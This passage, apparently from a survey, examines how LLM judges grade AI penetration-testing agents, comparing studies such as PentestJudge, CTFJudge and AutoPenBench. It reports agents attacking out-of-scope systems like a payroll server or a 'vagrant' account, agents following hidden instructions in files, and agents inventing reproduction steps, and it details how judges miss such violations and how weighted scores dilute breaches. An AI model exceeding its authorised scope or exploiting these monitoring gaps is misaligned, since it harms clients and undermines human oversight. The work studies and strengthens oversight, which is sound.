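The judge now searches for the address and finds it in the output of call 31, a scan that detected file sharing switched on at 10.0.4.17. The address isn't in any input. The agent had typed only a range of addresses, 10.0.4.0/24, which includes the server, so searching the inputs for the server's name or address would have missed this call.

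The scan is already a violation under the client's definition, but the judge should keep reading because the client will want to know what happened next. In call 33, the agent saves a list of every machine with file sharing to targets.txt. In call 57, it tries a stolen password on each machine in that list. The command prints only successful logins, and there were none on PAYROLL01, so neither the server's name nor its address appears in call 57. The judge has to combine calls 31, 33 and 57 to conclude that the agent tried to log in to the payroll server. It can then mark the criterion as not met and cite those calls, which a person can check in a few minutes.

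If the judge had found nothing, its verdict would have been much harder to check. One call can prove that the agent touched the server, but to show that it never did, the judge has to rule out every call. In Caldwell and colleagues' study, the rubric put an account named "vagrant" out of scope, and the agent attacked it in some runs. Many open models looked at a handful of calls, saw no mention of the account and wrongly passed the agent, while the leading commercial models searched for the name and found it. A judge that reads 10 of 138 calls at random has only a 7% chance of seeing a single call that shows a violation. A judge that passes an agent should therefore list its searches, including the aliases and address ranges it tried.

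A judge can't find evidence that the record leaves out. If one of the agent's tools is itself an agent, the trajectories in *PentestJudge* contain only that second agent's final response, so the judge might not see that it connected to PAYROLL01. The survey by You and colleagues describes judges that go outside the record by rerunning code or inspecting the live system. In a client's network, such a judge would need permission, just as a human tester would, and the system might have changed since the test. Read-only access to saved network logs would be safer and, for this criterion, probably more useful.

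Extra tools don't always improve a judge. You et al. compared five judges that use tools or several cooperating models on three benchmarks and found uneven gains. But these benchmarks mostly test whether a judge prefers the same answers that people do, so they reveal little about how well it can find missing evidence.

### Comparing the agent with an expert

A judge needs less security knowledge if it can compare the agent's work with a good solution. Shao, Rani and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents*, do this with CTFJudge, a system for grading attempts at capture-the-flag challenges. One model turns an expert's written solution into numbered steps, another does the same with the agent's trajectory, and a third compares the two. It scores the agent from 0 to 1 on six factors, which are its understanding of the vulnerability, reconnaissance, exploitation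 method, technical accuracy, efficiency and adaptability. The CTF Competency Index is their weighted average:

CCI(T, G) = Σ wᵢFᵢ(T, G), with Σ wᵢ = 1

T is the summary of the agent's trajectory, G is the summary of the expert's solution, and Fᵢ is the score on factor i. Shao and colleagues give each factor a weight of one sixth.

Good work that fails a flag check can still score well on the index. An extended version, *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents* (2025), describes an agent that had to turn a file of numbers into a QR code and scan it. The agent produced the image but couldn't decode it with the software available. The agent scored 0.75 on every factor, whereas a flag check would have given it 0.

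It is less clear whether the six factors measure six different things. In each of the three case studies in the extended version, the judge gave all six factors the same score (1 in one case, 0 in another and 0.75 for the QR code). But average scores across many runs differ between factors, so the judge scores them differently at least some of the time.

The index also depends heavily on which solution the expert wrote down, since each challenge has only one written solution. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 32 of the 50 challenges and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 24, yet Flash had the lower index. Shao and colleagues conclude that Flash worked less systematically, but its index would also be lower if it found valid routes that the experts didn't describe.

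A reference solution offers little help with the payroll server. An agent could follow the expert's route, scan PAYROLL01 on the way, and still match the reference closely. The evaluator of a real penetration test usually has no reference solution anyway, because nobody knows in advance how to break into the client's network.

### Checking milestones

An evaluator can list the events that mark progress and ask the judge whether each one happened, instead of comparing whole solutions. *AutoPenBench* (Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues, 2024) does this for 33 penetration-testing tasks. In one of the easier tasks, the agent has to find the target machine, identify its remote-login service, obtain a password, log in, discover that the account can run commands as administrator, become administrator, read the flag and submit it. An agent's progress rate is the share of these eight milestones it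 reaches, so an agent that logs in and then gets stuck scores 4/8, or 0.5.

GPT-4o receives the execution log and one milestone at a time. If the agent reached the milestone, GPT-4o has to identify the step and command that achieved it. A person can check the answer quickly because it refers to a specific place in the log, and Gioacchini and colleagues allow people to correct the model's mistakes manually.

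Milestones are difficult to define because most tasks have more than one solution. Gioacchini and colleagues word theirs generally, so that an agent gets credit for finding the password whether it used a password-guessing tool or guessed by hand. But an agent that got in through a software flaw, without a password, would still miss that milestone. Al-Kaswan and colleagues, who took their checkpoints from published solutions, recommend a separate list of checkpoints for each valid solution. They also warn that a published solution may skip steps or merge several into one.

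Milestones measure progress, but an evaluator can use the same form of question to assess conduct. For example, the evaluator can ask the judge to name the first call, if any, in which the agent contacted PAYROLL01. The judge must then cite evidence for any violation it reports, but it can still answer "none" without searching the record thoroughly.

### Combining several judges

Evaluators can try to make up for one judge's weaknesses by adding more judges. If the judges work in sequence, each can specialise, but later ones inherit earlier mistakes, as the negative kappas in the summarising experiment show. If they discuss the case, one may point out a call that the others missed. You et al. warn that the judges' agreement can also suppress useful evidence from a minority.

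Judges can instead work separately and vote. Caldwell and colleagues ran each judge five times on three penetration tests and found that its overall accuracy barely changed, so they expect little benefit from a majority vote among copies of the same model. The stable accuracy suggests that repeated runs share most of their mistakes, though individual verdicts could still have changed if errors on different criteria cancelled out. Caldwell and colleagues suggest using different models for different categories of requirement, because the models they tested had different strengths.

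A majority vote among judges, like one among experts, can miss a line that only one of them found. For the payroll server, it makes more sense to flag the run if any judge reports a violation. Suppose each of three judges catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 4% of clean runs, and their errors are independent. Under this rule, they together catch 99% of violations and wrongly flag about 12% of clean runs. A person can quickly dismiss many of the false alarms by reading the calls the judge cited. The gain is much smaller if the judges tend to miss the same violations.

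### How the verdicts add up

After the judges have graded every leaf of a rubric tree, the evaluator has to turn the verdicts into a result. In the weighted average that *PentestJudge* uses, wᵢ is the weight of each leaf or smaller branch and sᵢ is its score, which for a leaf is 1 or 0:

branch score = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Suppose the rubric has two branches, objectives with a weight of 3 and scope with a weight of 1. An agent that achieves every objective and fails everything under scope scores (3 × 1 + 1 × 0) / 4, or 0.75, which looks fairly good.

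In a deeper tree, a breach can lower the total score even less. If the scope branch has four equally weighted leaves and the agent fails only the one about PAYROLL01, the branch scores 0.75 and the whole test scores 0.94. A leaf's influence on the total is its share of its branch multiplied by the branch's share of the tree, here ¼ × ¼, or 1/16. If a careful evaluator adds 12 more equally weighted scope requirements, the PAYROLL01 leaf's influence falls to 1/64.

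An alternative is to pass a run only if it meets every criterion. This rule fails a run for any breach the judge finds, including one it finds by mistake. If the judge grades each of 20 criteria correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, a fully compliant run has a 36% chance of passing (0.95²⁰). To pass 90% of compliant runs, the judge would need to be right about 99.5% of the time on each criterion.

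Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs contain one violation each. At 95% accuracy, the rule fails about 98 of those 100, but it also fails about 577 of the 900 compliant runs. About 85% of the failed runs would contain no violation.

These figures change if errors are correlated. The judge still makes an average of one mistake per run, but the mistakes cluster in fewer runs. In the extreme case, it grades all 20 criteria correctly in 95% of runs and all 20 wrongly in the rest, so 95% of compliant runs pass. In an intermediate case, the judge might misunderstand the record and grade every criterion wrongly in 4% of runs, and make independent mistakes on about 1% of criteria in the others. Its accuracy on each criterion would still be 95%, and 78% of compliant runs would pass.

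Correlated errors are dangerous when they make a judge too lenient. If an agent breaks five rules and the judge has an independent 5% chance of missing each violation, it will miss all five about three times in ten million. If the judge relies on a summary that can omit the evidence for all five, the chance of missing them all could be as high as 5%. This risk is greater for judges that grade every criterion from the same summary than for judges that search the full record separately for each one.

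Average accuracy can also hide one badly worded criterion. A judge that is always right on 19 criteria and always wrong on the twentieth has an accuracy of 95%, but it will fail every run that meets all 20. The evaluator can find this problem only by checking accuracy on each criterion separately, and rewriting the criterion might fix it.

An evaluator can combine the two rules by requiring a pass on a few critical criteria and averaging the rest. With three critical criteria, each judged independently with the same 95% accuracy, 86% of compliant runs pass. Before the test, the client has to decide which criteria are critical, and the evaluator should report any failure on them separately from the average.

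## What comparisons with security experts have found

LLM judges agree most with security experts when they compare a written report with a list of known answers. Agreement is lower and less predictable when they judge whether an agent behaved properly. Four studies cover this range. *From Controlled to the Wild* (Conde, Mendes et al., 2026) used a judge to match reported vulnerabilities to known flaws. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen et al., 2026) used three judges to grade reports about hacked servers. *PentestJudge* (Caldwell et al.) graded whole penetration tests. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) compared judges with human annotators on tasks involving fraud and leaked data, which are close to security work but don't need a penetration tester to grade them.

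| Study | What the judges graded | Who supplied the human labels | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conde and colleagues | 50 reported vulnerabilities, against a list of known flaws | Security researchers | About 1 error in 50 for the chosen judge |
| Wang and colleagues | Incident reports, against expert-written checkpoints | One security expert | Weighted kappa of 0.94 |
| Caldwell and colleagues | Trajectories of three penetration tests, against a rubric | Experienced penetration testers | F1 of 0.83 for the best judge |
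| Seah and colleagues | Trajectories of fraud and data-leakage tasks in nine languages | Annotators from government AI institutes | Disagreement on 15% to 41% of tasks |

The measures differ too much for the last column to serve as a ranking.

### Matching reported vulnerabilities to known flaws

*From Controlled to the Wild* comes from a team mostly employed by Ethiack, a Portuguese security company whose EthiBench code is based on the paper's method. Security researchers first listed 108 vulnerabilities in three deliberately insecure web applications. An LLM judge then compares each finding an agent reports with every entry on the list and decides which entries describe the same vulnerability. The judge may link one finding to several entries, because descriptions are often too vague to identify a single match.

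An algorithm then pairs findings with entries, making as many pairs as possible while using each finding and each entry at most once. Suppose the agent in the running example submits two findings about a file server. The first is that its login protection is weak, which fits two known flaws, a guessable password and no lockout after failed attempts. The second is that the password is guessable, which fits only the password flaw. The algorithm pairs the first finding with the missing lockout, because pairing it with the password would leave the second finding unmatched, and counts two discoveries. A third finding about the password would count as a duplicate, and a finding with no link to any entry would count as invalid.

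This rule resolves ambiguous cases in the agent's favor. If the vague finding was also about the password, the agent found one flaw but got credit for two. Conde and colleagues recommend that experts regularly review entries that match several findings and rewrite any that are too broad.

To check the judge, security researchers examined findings from the experiments and selected 50. Of these, 25 were valid, each matching a different known flaw, and 25 were invalid. Four small, cheap models each graded the set three times. GPT-5.4 Mini made about one error per 50 findings, treating a valid finding as a duplicate. Gemini 3 Flash was also reliable. Conde and colleagues chose GPT-5.4 Mini for the rest of their work.

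An error rate of 2% is very good, but 50 findings are too few to establish it precisely. One error in a random sample of that size would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%. This sample wasn't random, and the researchers may have left out findings that were hard to classify. They also used the same 50 findings to choose the judge and to report its accuracy, which tends to overstate the accuracy of the chosen judge. Every valid finding matched a different flaw, so there were no real duplicates with which to test how well the method recognises them.

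The judge also checks only whether a finding is on the list. If an agent discovers a real flaw that the researchers missed, the finding counts as invalid until an expert reviews it and adds the flaw to the list. The prompt includes the agent's steps for reproducing the flaw, but instructs the judge only to decide whether the agent's description and the listed one refer to the same vulnerability. An agent that guessed a common flaw and made up the steps could therefore get full credit if the flaw happened to exist.

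The judge is probably accurate enough to compare agents. The precision of two of the tested agents differed by about 14%, much more than one error in 50 could explain. But Conde and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't grade conduct.

### Grading reports about hacked servers

Wang and colleagues, from Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, tested agents on incident response, the work that follows a successful attack. Each agent gets a read-only copy of a hacked server's disk and the alerts from a security product. It writes reports on the intrusion and the server's weaknesses, and a plan for fixing them. The team had set up and attacked all ten servers themselves, so they knew what the agents should find.

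Security experts turned this knowledge into 280 checkpoints. One might concern a scheduled task that the attacker left behind to regain access. On each checkpoint, an agent can earn up to 3 points for detection (finding the problem, giving enough evidence and identifying the right cause) and up to 2 for planning (proposing a correct fix and making it complete). Three judges, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, score the reports separately, and the benchmark uses the average of their scores.

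Wang and colleagues randomly drew 60 checkpoints covering all ten servers. Without seeing the judges' scores, a security expert graded ten trajectories on each checkpoint, for a total of 600 grades. The expert's and judges' scores had a correlation of 0.96 and a weighted kappa of 0.94. The mean absolute error was 0.15, apparently in points on the original scales. The scores were within one point of each other on 98% of checkpoints, and the judges were slightly stricter than the expert.

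This kappa uses quadratic weights, so the penalty for a disagreement grows with the square of its size. On the detection scale, a one-point disagreement is penalized a ninth as much as a three-point one. Suppose an expert's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 3, and a judge gives the same score 85% of the time and is off by one point otherwise. The mean error is then 0.15 and the quadratic kappa is about 0.94, as in the study, while plain kappa would be about 0.80. A judge can therefore reach a kappa of 0.94 while giving a wrong score in about one of every seven cases, as long as the errors are small.

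The main text doesn't specify whether the expert was compared with each judge separately or with the average of all three. The average seems more likely. Any two judges gave the same score on only 72% to 75% of checkpoints, so they must have differed by at least a quarter of a point on average. The expert could have been closer to each judge than the judges were to one another only if the expert's score usually fell between theirs. Averaging would explain the closer agreement more simply, because when one of three judges scores a point too low, the average is only a third of a point too low. If the expert was compared with the average, the published figures describe a panel of three large models, and a firm that uses one judge should expect somewhat worse agreement.

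The expert and the judges may also have read different material. The judges read the agents' reports, while Wang and colleagues describe the expert as grading trajectories. If the expert read the full record, the close agreement would be more impressive, because it would suggest that the reports contained most of what the expert needed.

The study used only one expert, so it can't show how closely a second would have agreed. Its agreement figures also combine detection and planning, and they mix very different checkpoints. Some cover whether the agent found a particular malicious file, while others cover how honest or thorough the investigation was. Agreement on honesty and thoroughness could be much lower without changing the overall figures much. The agents also varied a lot in quality, with average detection scores between 52% and 79%, and such variation tends to raise correlations.

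These results are still a good reason to use LLM judges when experts have already written down what a report should contain. They provide little evidence about whether a judge can recognise misconduct, because the agents worked on a read-only copy of a disk, where they could do little harm, and the checkpoints concern what the agents found and recommended.

### Grading a whole penetration test

Caldwell and colleagues tested how well judges could grade both an agent's conduct and its results. An agent running on GPT-4.1 attacked their practice network, and 13 models, all available by mid-2025, graded three of its trajectories five times each. The best judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the experts on 85% of requirements and had an F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.49 for a judge that passed or failed each requirement at random.

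Caldwell and colleagues also divided the requirements into three categories. Objectives are outcomes, such as reaching a particular machine. Operational security covers how the agent worked, such as whether it checked for security software that might detect it. Tradecraft covers persistence and thoroughness, such as trying several techniques before giving up. The table shows F1 scores for seven of the 13 judges and the cost of grading one penetration test.

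| Judge | Overall | Objectives | Operational security | Tradecraft | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.79 | $8.95 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.80 | $5.15 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.66 | $1.81 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.60 | $0.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.41 | $14.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.16 | $0.16 |
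| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.73 | $0.42 |

Overall F1 is a poor measure of how well a judge grades conduct, because objectives make up most of the rubric. Claude 3.5 Haiku has an overall F1 of 0.74 and costs $0.82, but its score on operational security is close to zero. GPT-4.1 mini has a lower overall score and costs half as much, yet it is one of the best judges of operational security. Claude Sonnet 4, the most expensive judge, does badly on both conduct categories. A firm that chose a judge by overall F1 or price could easily pick one that grades conduct poorly.

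Ten of the 13 judges scored lower on operational security than on objectives. The exceptions were the two GPT-4.1 models and Kimi K2, an open model. Caldwell and colleagues suspect that differences in training explain the pattern. GPT-4.1 may also be better at following the work of an agent that runs on GPT-4.1. The researchers would have had to test agents built on other models to rule this out.

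The order of the best judges is uncertain too, because their 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.83 ± 0.05 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 0.79 ± 0.10 for GPT-4.1 and 0.79 ± 0.04 for Kimi K2). These intervals are likely to be too narrow for predicting performance on new tests. They reflect how much the scores changed when a judge regraded the same three attempts by one agent at one task on one network. Caldwell and colleagues don't report how many requirements each category contained, so a very low score could come from a few verdicts.

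It is also unclear how they calculated F1. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite has an overall score of 0.72, although its best category score is only 0.56. If the overall and category scores came from the same verdicts and measured F1 for a single class, such as requirements that the agent met, the overall score would lie between the lowest and highest category scores. The published scores are therefore probably averages over the two classes, repeated gradings, or both. This matters most in small categories where nearly all requirements were met or nearly all were missed, because a few errors on the rarer verdict can then lower the score a lot.

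The human labels also have a weakness, because the experts who graded the trajectories had helped write the rubric. They knew what each requirement was supposed to mean, while the judges had only the wording. This may partly explain why the experts never disagreed with one another. Some of the judges' errors may also be due to faults in the wording. Caldwell and colleagues found that more specific requirements improved F1, but they don't report by how much.

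### Is checking easier than doing?

Caldwell and colleagues suggest that judging a penetration test may be easier than carrying one out. GPT-4.1 carried out the tests, and much cheaper models graded its work with F1 scores above 0.7. They contrast this with earlier research on software engineering, in which a judge had to be about as capable as the model it graded. If they are right, a firm could supervise a powerful agent with a small, inexpensive judge, and supervision might remain affordable as agents improve.

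The experiment doesn't really test whether checking a penetration test is easier than carrying one out. Showing that would require a model that can't carry out the test but can grade it reliably. Caldwell and colleagues didn't have the judge models attempt the test, so the study doesn't measure how well they could do it. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite might well have failed to take over the domain, but it wasn't a reliable judge either, scoring 0.06 and 0.16 on the two conduct categories. Kimi K2 was a much better judge in every category, but the study gives no evidence that it was worse than GPT-4.1 at hacking.

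Experts had also given the judges, but not the agent, a breakdown of the assignment into small yes-or-no questions. Producing that breakdown is a large part of evaluating a penetration test, and a model that can answer the questions might still be unable to decide which ones to ask.

The claim is most plausible for outcomes. An agent may need dozens of successful steps to become domain administrator, while a judge may need to find only one line that proves it. Prohibitions can be harder to judge than to obey. The agent in the running example can obey the rule about PAYROLL01 by leaving one address out of its scans, but the judge has to check the whole record to confirm that it did.

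### Disagreements about fraud and leaked data

Seah and colleagues describe a joint testing exercise involving government AI institutes and offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The participants gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The tools were simulated, so the agents couldn't steal money or leak real data.

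Some tasks openly asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the user's request was harmless, but a file or web page contained hidden instructions from an attacker. A third group consisted of harmless requests that an agent could easily handle badly, such as posting a set of messages when one of them contained a password. Human annotators and two judge models marked each run as a pass or a fail. The published results identify the judge models only as Model C, a large commercial model, and Model D, a smaller open model that officially supports only English.

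Model C disagreed with the human annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks and Model D on 23% to 41%, depending on the language. These figures don't correct for agreement by chance. The annotators passed about 35% of runs overall. If the judges had passed a similar share, 15% disagreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.67 and 41% to about 0.10, which is barely better than chance. This conversion is rough because pass rates differed between languages.

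In Farsi, Model C disagreed with the annotators on only 4% of tasks in which a file contained hidden instructions, but on 23.3% of openly harmful requests and 43.5% of harmless requests that an agent could handle badly. Judging the hidden-instruction tasks mostly means deciding whether the agent followed the instructions, while judging the risky but harmless requests means deciding what a sensible assistant should have done. Disagreement also varied by type of task in French, where Model C disagreed on 10% of fraud tasks and 20% of data-leakage tasks, and Model D on 14% and 34%.

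Seah and colleagues identify two common causes of disagreement. Sometimes the judge and the annotator disagreed about whether the request was harmful. In one case, a user asked the agent to transfer money from stolen accounts, and the judges considered the request harmless. In other cases, both recognized that the request was harmful but disagreed about the agent's response. If an agent started a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, annotators failed it for partial compliance, while some judges passed it because it hadn't finished the task.

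The first kind of error may have been partly avoidable. The prompt required judges to identify the type of task, although the evaluators already knew it. France's institute wrote a version without this question and tried it as a proof of concept. In penetration testing, too, it seems sensible to give the judge known facts, such as a client's statement that PAYROLL01 was off limits.

The two judges were usually more lenient than the human annotators, but both were stricter in Mandarin Chinese. In Farsi, Model D was too lenient in most of its disagreements about fraud and too strict in most of its disagreements about leaked data. Making Model D uniformly stricter therefore wouldn't fix its verdicts.

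The human labels were also uncertain. Annotators sometimes reached different verdicts on the same trajectory, and some were quicker than others to mark a run as impossible to assess. Seah and colleagues excluded those runs when they calculated disagreement, which probably lowered the figures, since such runs are hard for everyone. They also write in one place that annotators could refer to the judges' verdicts, and in another that the verdicts were kept separate to avoid influencing them. If annotators did consult the verdicts, independent labels would probably have disagreed with the judges even more often.

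The exercise also included hacking challenges, but an agent's success depended on whether it captured a flag. A language model then searched the transcripts for problems such as repeated actions and made-up solutions. Seah and colleagues warn that these searches produce both false alarms and misses, and their main results don't compare the search findings with human labels. The disagreement rates of 15% to 41% therefore apply only to fraud and leaked data, and can't be used as an error rate for security tasks.

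### Why the results differ

Some of the gap between the studies comes from the choice of metric. The best judge in *PentestJudge* agreed with experts on 85% of requirements and had an F1 of 0.83. The hypothetical judge in the example above also matched the expert's exact score 85% of the time, but its quadratic kappa was 0.94. The two agreement rates aren't fully comparable, because matching a score on a four-point scale is harder than matching a yes or no. The choice of metric can't explain the results of the joint exercise, where raw agreement was between 59% and 85%.

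The best-supported explanation is that judges do worse when a criterion calls for interpretation. The Farsi results support this because disagreement rises from 4% to 43.5% while the language and the judge stay the same. *PentestJudge* similarly had each judge grade every category on the same three trajectories, and most judges scored lower on conduct than on objectives. But GPT-4.1 did well on all three categories, so at least one judge can grade conduct well. Security knowledge, or skill at searching a long record, may matter as much as the need for interpretation.

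It is harder to tell whether judges do better with reports than with trajectories. The two studies with the highest agreement used reports, but they also gave the judge a list of known answers, so either difference could explain the result. The joint exercise suggests that length isn't the only problem with trajectories. Its tasks were simple requests with simulated tools, so the records were probably much shorter than the record of a penetration test with 138 tool calls, yet disagreement was still high. A direct test would have the same judge apply the same criteria to the agent's report and to the full trajectory.

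The number of experts could also matter, but none of these studies shows how. Wang and colleagues used one expert, and neither Conde and colleagues nor Caldwell and colleagues say how many they used. Researchers would have to compare the same LLM verdicts with those of individual experts and those of a panel to find out.

Newer models may be better judges. The studies with the highest agreement used models from 2026, but they also had the easiest grading tasks, so the effect of newer models can't be separated from the effect of easier tasks. In *PentestJudge*, Claude Sonnet 4 did worse than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In *ScopeJudge*, a 2026 study of conduct, the best judge still had a lower F1 than the average expert. Rerunning *PentestJudge* with current models on the original trajectories and labels would test more directly whether newer models are better judges. Grading all three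 trajectories five times would cost about $213, even at the price of Claude Sonnet 4, the most expensive judge in the study.

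## Where model judges go wrong

Voting won't correct a misread rule, and a clearer rule won't help a judge that stops after reading ten of 138 tool calls, so the two failures need different remedies. Researchers have described such failures much better than they have tested the remedies.

| Failure | Possible remedy | Evidence for the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The judge passes a run after reading only part of it | Make it search the record or check every step | Checking every step worked in a simulated support desk |
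| It misreads a security term | Define the term in the criterion | Corrected the documented case |
| It adds a requirement of its own | State what the criterion doesn't cover | Corrected the documented case |
| It repeats the same mistake in every run | Rewrite the criterion or use different models | Indirect |
| It does worse on long records or hard criteria | Allow more reasoning, or split the record into steps | Reasoning helped on some criteria; splitting made a judge too lenient |
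| It prefers longer runs or overlooks wrong tool calls | Mention length in the prompt | None for trajectories |
| It favours models from its own family | Use judges from several companies | Little sign of the problem so far |

### Stopping before the end of the record

Judges that read too little do worst on requirements that forbid something. For example, many open models in *PentestJudge* overlooked the agent's attack on the out-of-scope "vagrant" account. They could have searched the whole record for the name, but Caldwell and colleagues found that they tended to open calls one at a time, so supplying a search tool is not enough. Kimi K2 was the exception among the open models, and Caldwell and colleagues suggest that its developer trained it with long tasks in mind.

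Some evidence supports choosing a judge that uses tools well, since the models that searched for the account found it. An evaluator could also use ordinary code to search for every known name and address of an excluded machine before the judge starts, and put the matching calls in the judge's prompt. The software that runs the judge could also track which calls the judge has opened, and reject a verdict of "no violation" until it has opened them all. Both measures require few resources, but Caldwell and colleagues didn't test either, and code can't search for an alias that nobody has listed.

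Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, used a simulated customer-support desk to test what happens when a judge has to check every step. A program inserted a single fault into correct runs, so Mohammadi knew the right verdict on all 400 runs. Four types of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. A fairly small judge model (14 billion parameters) was first given only the customer's request and the final reply. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with these faults, depending on the type.

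The judge can't have detected any faults, even though its flags look like partial success. For each faulty run, it saw exactly the same text as for the correct run from which Mohammadi had made it, so it must have flagged correct runs just as often. To reveal this, Mohammadi subtracts the judge's flag rate on the original runs from its flag rate on the faulty copies. The difference, which Mohammadi calls paired discrimination, was zero here.

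When the same model had to check each step, it flagged every fault of these four types and none of the 100 correct runs. With a sample that small, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. The second judge had more evidence as well as a more specific instruction, so comparing the two judges doesn't show how much the instruction contributed.

A penetration test is also harder to check step by step. Each fault in the support desk occurred in a single step. The agent in the running example, however, saved a list of targets in call 33 and tried a stolen password on all of them in call 57. A judge that examined only call 57 would see no mention of PAYROLL01.

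### Misreading security terms

Systems usually store a password as a hash, a scrambled form that is hard to reverse. An attacker can crack a stolen hash by scrambling guesses on their own computer until one matches. Brute-forcing a login instead involves sending guesses to the live system, which risks lockouts.

One requirement in *PentestJudge* said that the agent shouldn't brute-force credentials and mentioned tools such as Hydra, which sends guesses to live logins. Some of the leading commercial models failed the agent for cracking hashes, which people also describe as a brute-force method. Penetration testers understood the rule from its purpose and the tool it named, and none of the human graders had trouble with it.

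The judges' reading of the rule also made the assignment nearly impossible. Caldwell and colleagues list hash cracking among the intermediate steps the agent needed to become domain administrator, so an agent that followed the expected route would have broken the rule as the judges understood it. Evaluators can look for such conflicts by having the judge grade a run that experts consider exemplary. If the run fails a criterion, either the criterion or the judge needs correcting.

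A more specific requirement corrected the error. In the running example, the rule could say that the agent must not send repeated password guesses to a live service, but may crack stolen hashes on the testing laptop. The study covers only three trajectories from one task, so it can't show how well rewritten requirements work on new cases. Each rewrite also deals only with a misunderstanding that someone has already noticed.

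Some errors come from missing knowledge rather than unclear wording. Caldwell and colleagues point out that grading operational security requires knowing how a tool affects the systems around it, and the trajectory may not show this. A judge might understand a ban on creating unnecessary processes and still not know that a particular command creates one. Caldwell and colleagues suggest training judges on such information or letting them look it up, but they tested neither.

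### Adding requirements

A judge can also interpret a criterion correctly but grade something else. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 failed an agent on a requirement not to repeat scans because the agent had scanned too little. It listed techniques the agent hadn't tried, which may have been reasonable criticism but was irrelevant to that requirement.

The requirement's wording may have contributed to the error. It began by saying that the agent "stops making tool calls", so a judge could easily consider whether the agent had stopped at the right time. Caldwell and colleagues report that a more specific version also corrected the error. For a rule against repeated scans, the evaluator could add that the judge should ignore how thorough the agent was. Asking the judge to quote the part of the criterion that the agent broke may also help, since Claude Sonnet 4 would have found nothing to quote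 about unused techniques, but this still needs testing.

A larger model isn't necessarily a less strict judge. *iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a simulated iPhone with 26 apps. People and six judge models graded the same 128 runs by Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 had the lowest kappa with the human graders, 0.51, while the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini reached 0.77. GPT-5.4 wrongly passed one run and wrongly failed 27, about half of those that people had passed. Jang and colleagues don't establish whether it invented requirements or demanded too much evidence for the real ones. Reading its explanations for the 27 failures would help to tell which.

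### Repeating the same mistake

The scores in *PentestJudge* changed little between repeated runs, so Caldwell and colleagues expect little benefit from a majority vote among copies of one model. They report a largest variation of ±0.065, but their results table gives GPT-4.1 an interval of ±0.10.

A judge's overall accuracy can stay the same across runs whether it repeats its mistakes or makes different ones each time, so steady scores are weak evidence that it repeats them. Voting across runs would correct most of the mistakes that vary. To find out whether a judge repeats its mistakes, an evaluator has to count how often repeated runs give the same verdict on the same criterion.

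The documented errors suggest that judges repeat many of their mistakes from run to run. A judge that takes "brute-forcing" to include hash cracking will probably do so on most runs. Voting across several runs is more likely to help when a judge overlooks a line in one run and notices it in the next.

Different models might make different mistakes, which would make a mixed panel more useful. The *iOSWorld* results are only moderately encouraging. Excluding GPT-5.4, the judges, which came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had kappas of 0.67 to 0.79 with the human graders. Their agreement with one another, apparently also measured by kappa, was 0.74 to 0.90. If judges agree with each other more than with people, they may share mistakes that voting can't remove.

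Errors in the human labels could produce the same pattern, because a wrong label lowers every judge's agreement with people without affecting the judges' agreement with each other. Only one person graded each run, so Jang and colleagues can't rule out label errors. Having a second person grade the runs where all the judges disagreed with the label would take fairly little work and would help settle the question.

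### Long records and hard criteria

Several studies have found that judges do worse on longer records. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) covers judges that read two trajectories and choose the better one, and models trained to score one trajectory at a time. Accuracy was fairly stable below 4,000 tokens but fell sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance. The judges that compared two trajectories declined most, probably because they had to read both at once. Random guessing would be right about half the time, so a result below chance suggests something drew these judges towards the worse trajectory.

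*AgentProcessBench* (2026) tests whether judges can grade each step and find the first error. On the longest quarter of trajectories, accuracy on individual steps fell by 3.8 to 13.5 percentage points, depending on the model, and accuracy at finding the first error fell by 10.8 to 21.7 points. Part of the second decline may occur even if accuracy on each step stays the same, because a judge has to be right about every step up to and including the first error to find it. A judge that is right about 95% of steps, with independent mistakes, will correctly locate a first error at step 5 about 77% of the time, but one at step 20 only 36% of the time.

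The decline on individual steps needs another explanation. The cause may be length itself or harder steps in long trajectories. One Gemini model got much worse on long trajectories when it answered without explicit reasoning but stayed relatively stable with it, so the long records must have contained enough information for good verdicts. But reasoning can help with hard steps as well as long records, so this result doesn't show which explanation is right.

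*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes it possible to compare several questions about the same long trajectory. The benchmark gives agents 305 desktop computer tasks, such as preparing a spreadsheet and then a report and a presentation based on it. The tasks have an average of 9.2 subgoals, which the agent must complete in order. Human annotators labelled every step of a trajectory, which took 5 to 20 hours per task. An experienced reviewer independently labelled the same steps before discussing them with the annotator.

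The judge reads the entire trajectory in one request, which can include hundreds of screenshots. The best judge was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting. Grading all the tasks cost about $250, or 82 cents per task. The step scores in this table are macro-averaged F1 multiplied by 100.

| What the grader decides | Kappa between annotator and reviewer | Human score | Judge's score |
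|---|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal a step is aimed at | 0.987 | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Whether that subgoal is feasible | 0.847 | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Whether the step makes progress | 0.869 | 94.1 | 74.7 |
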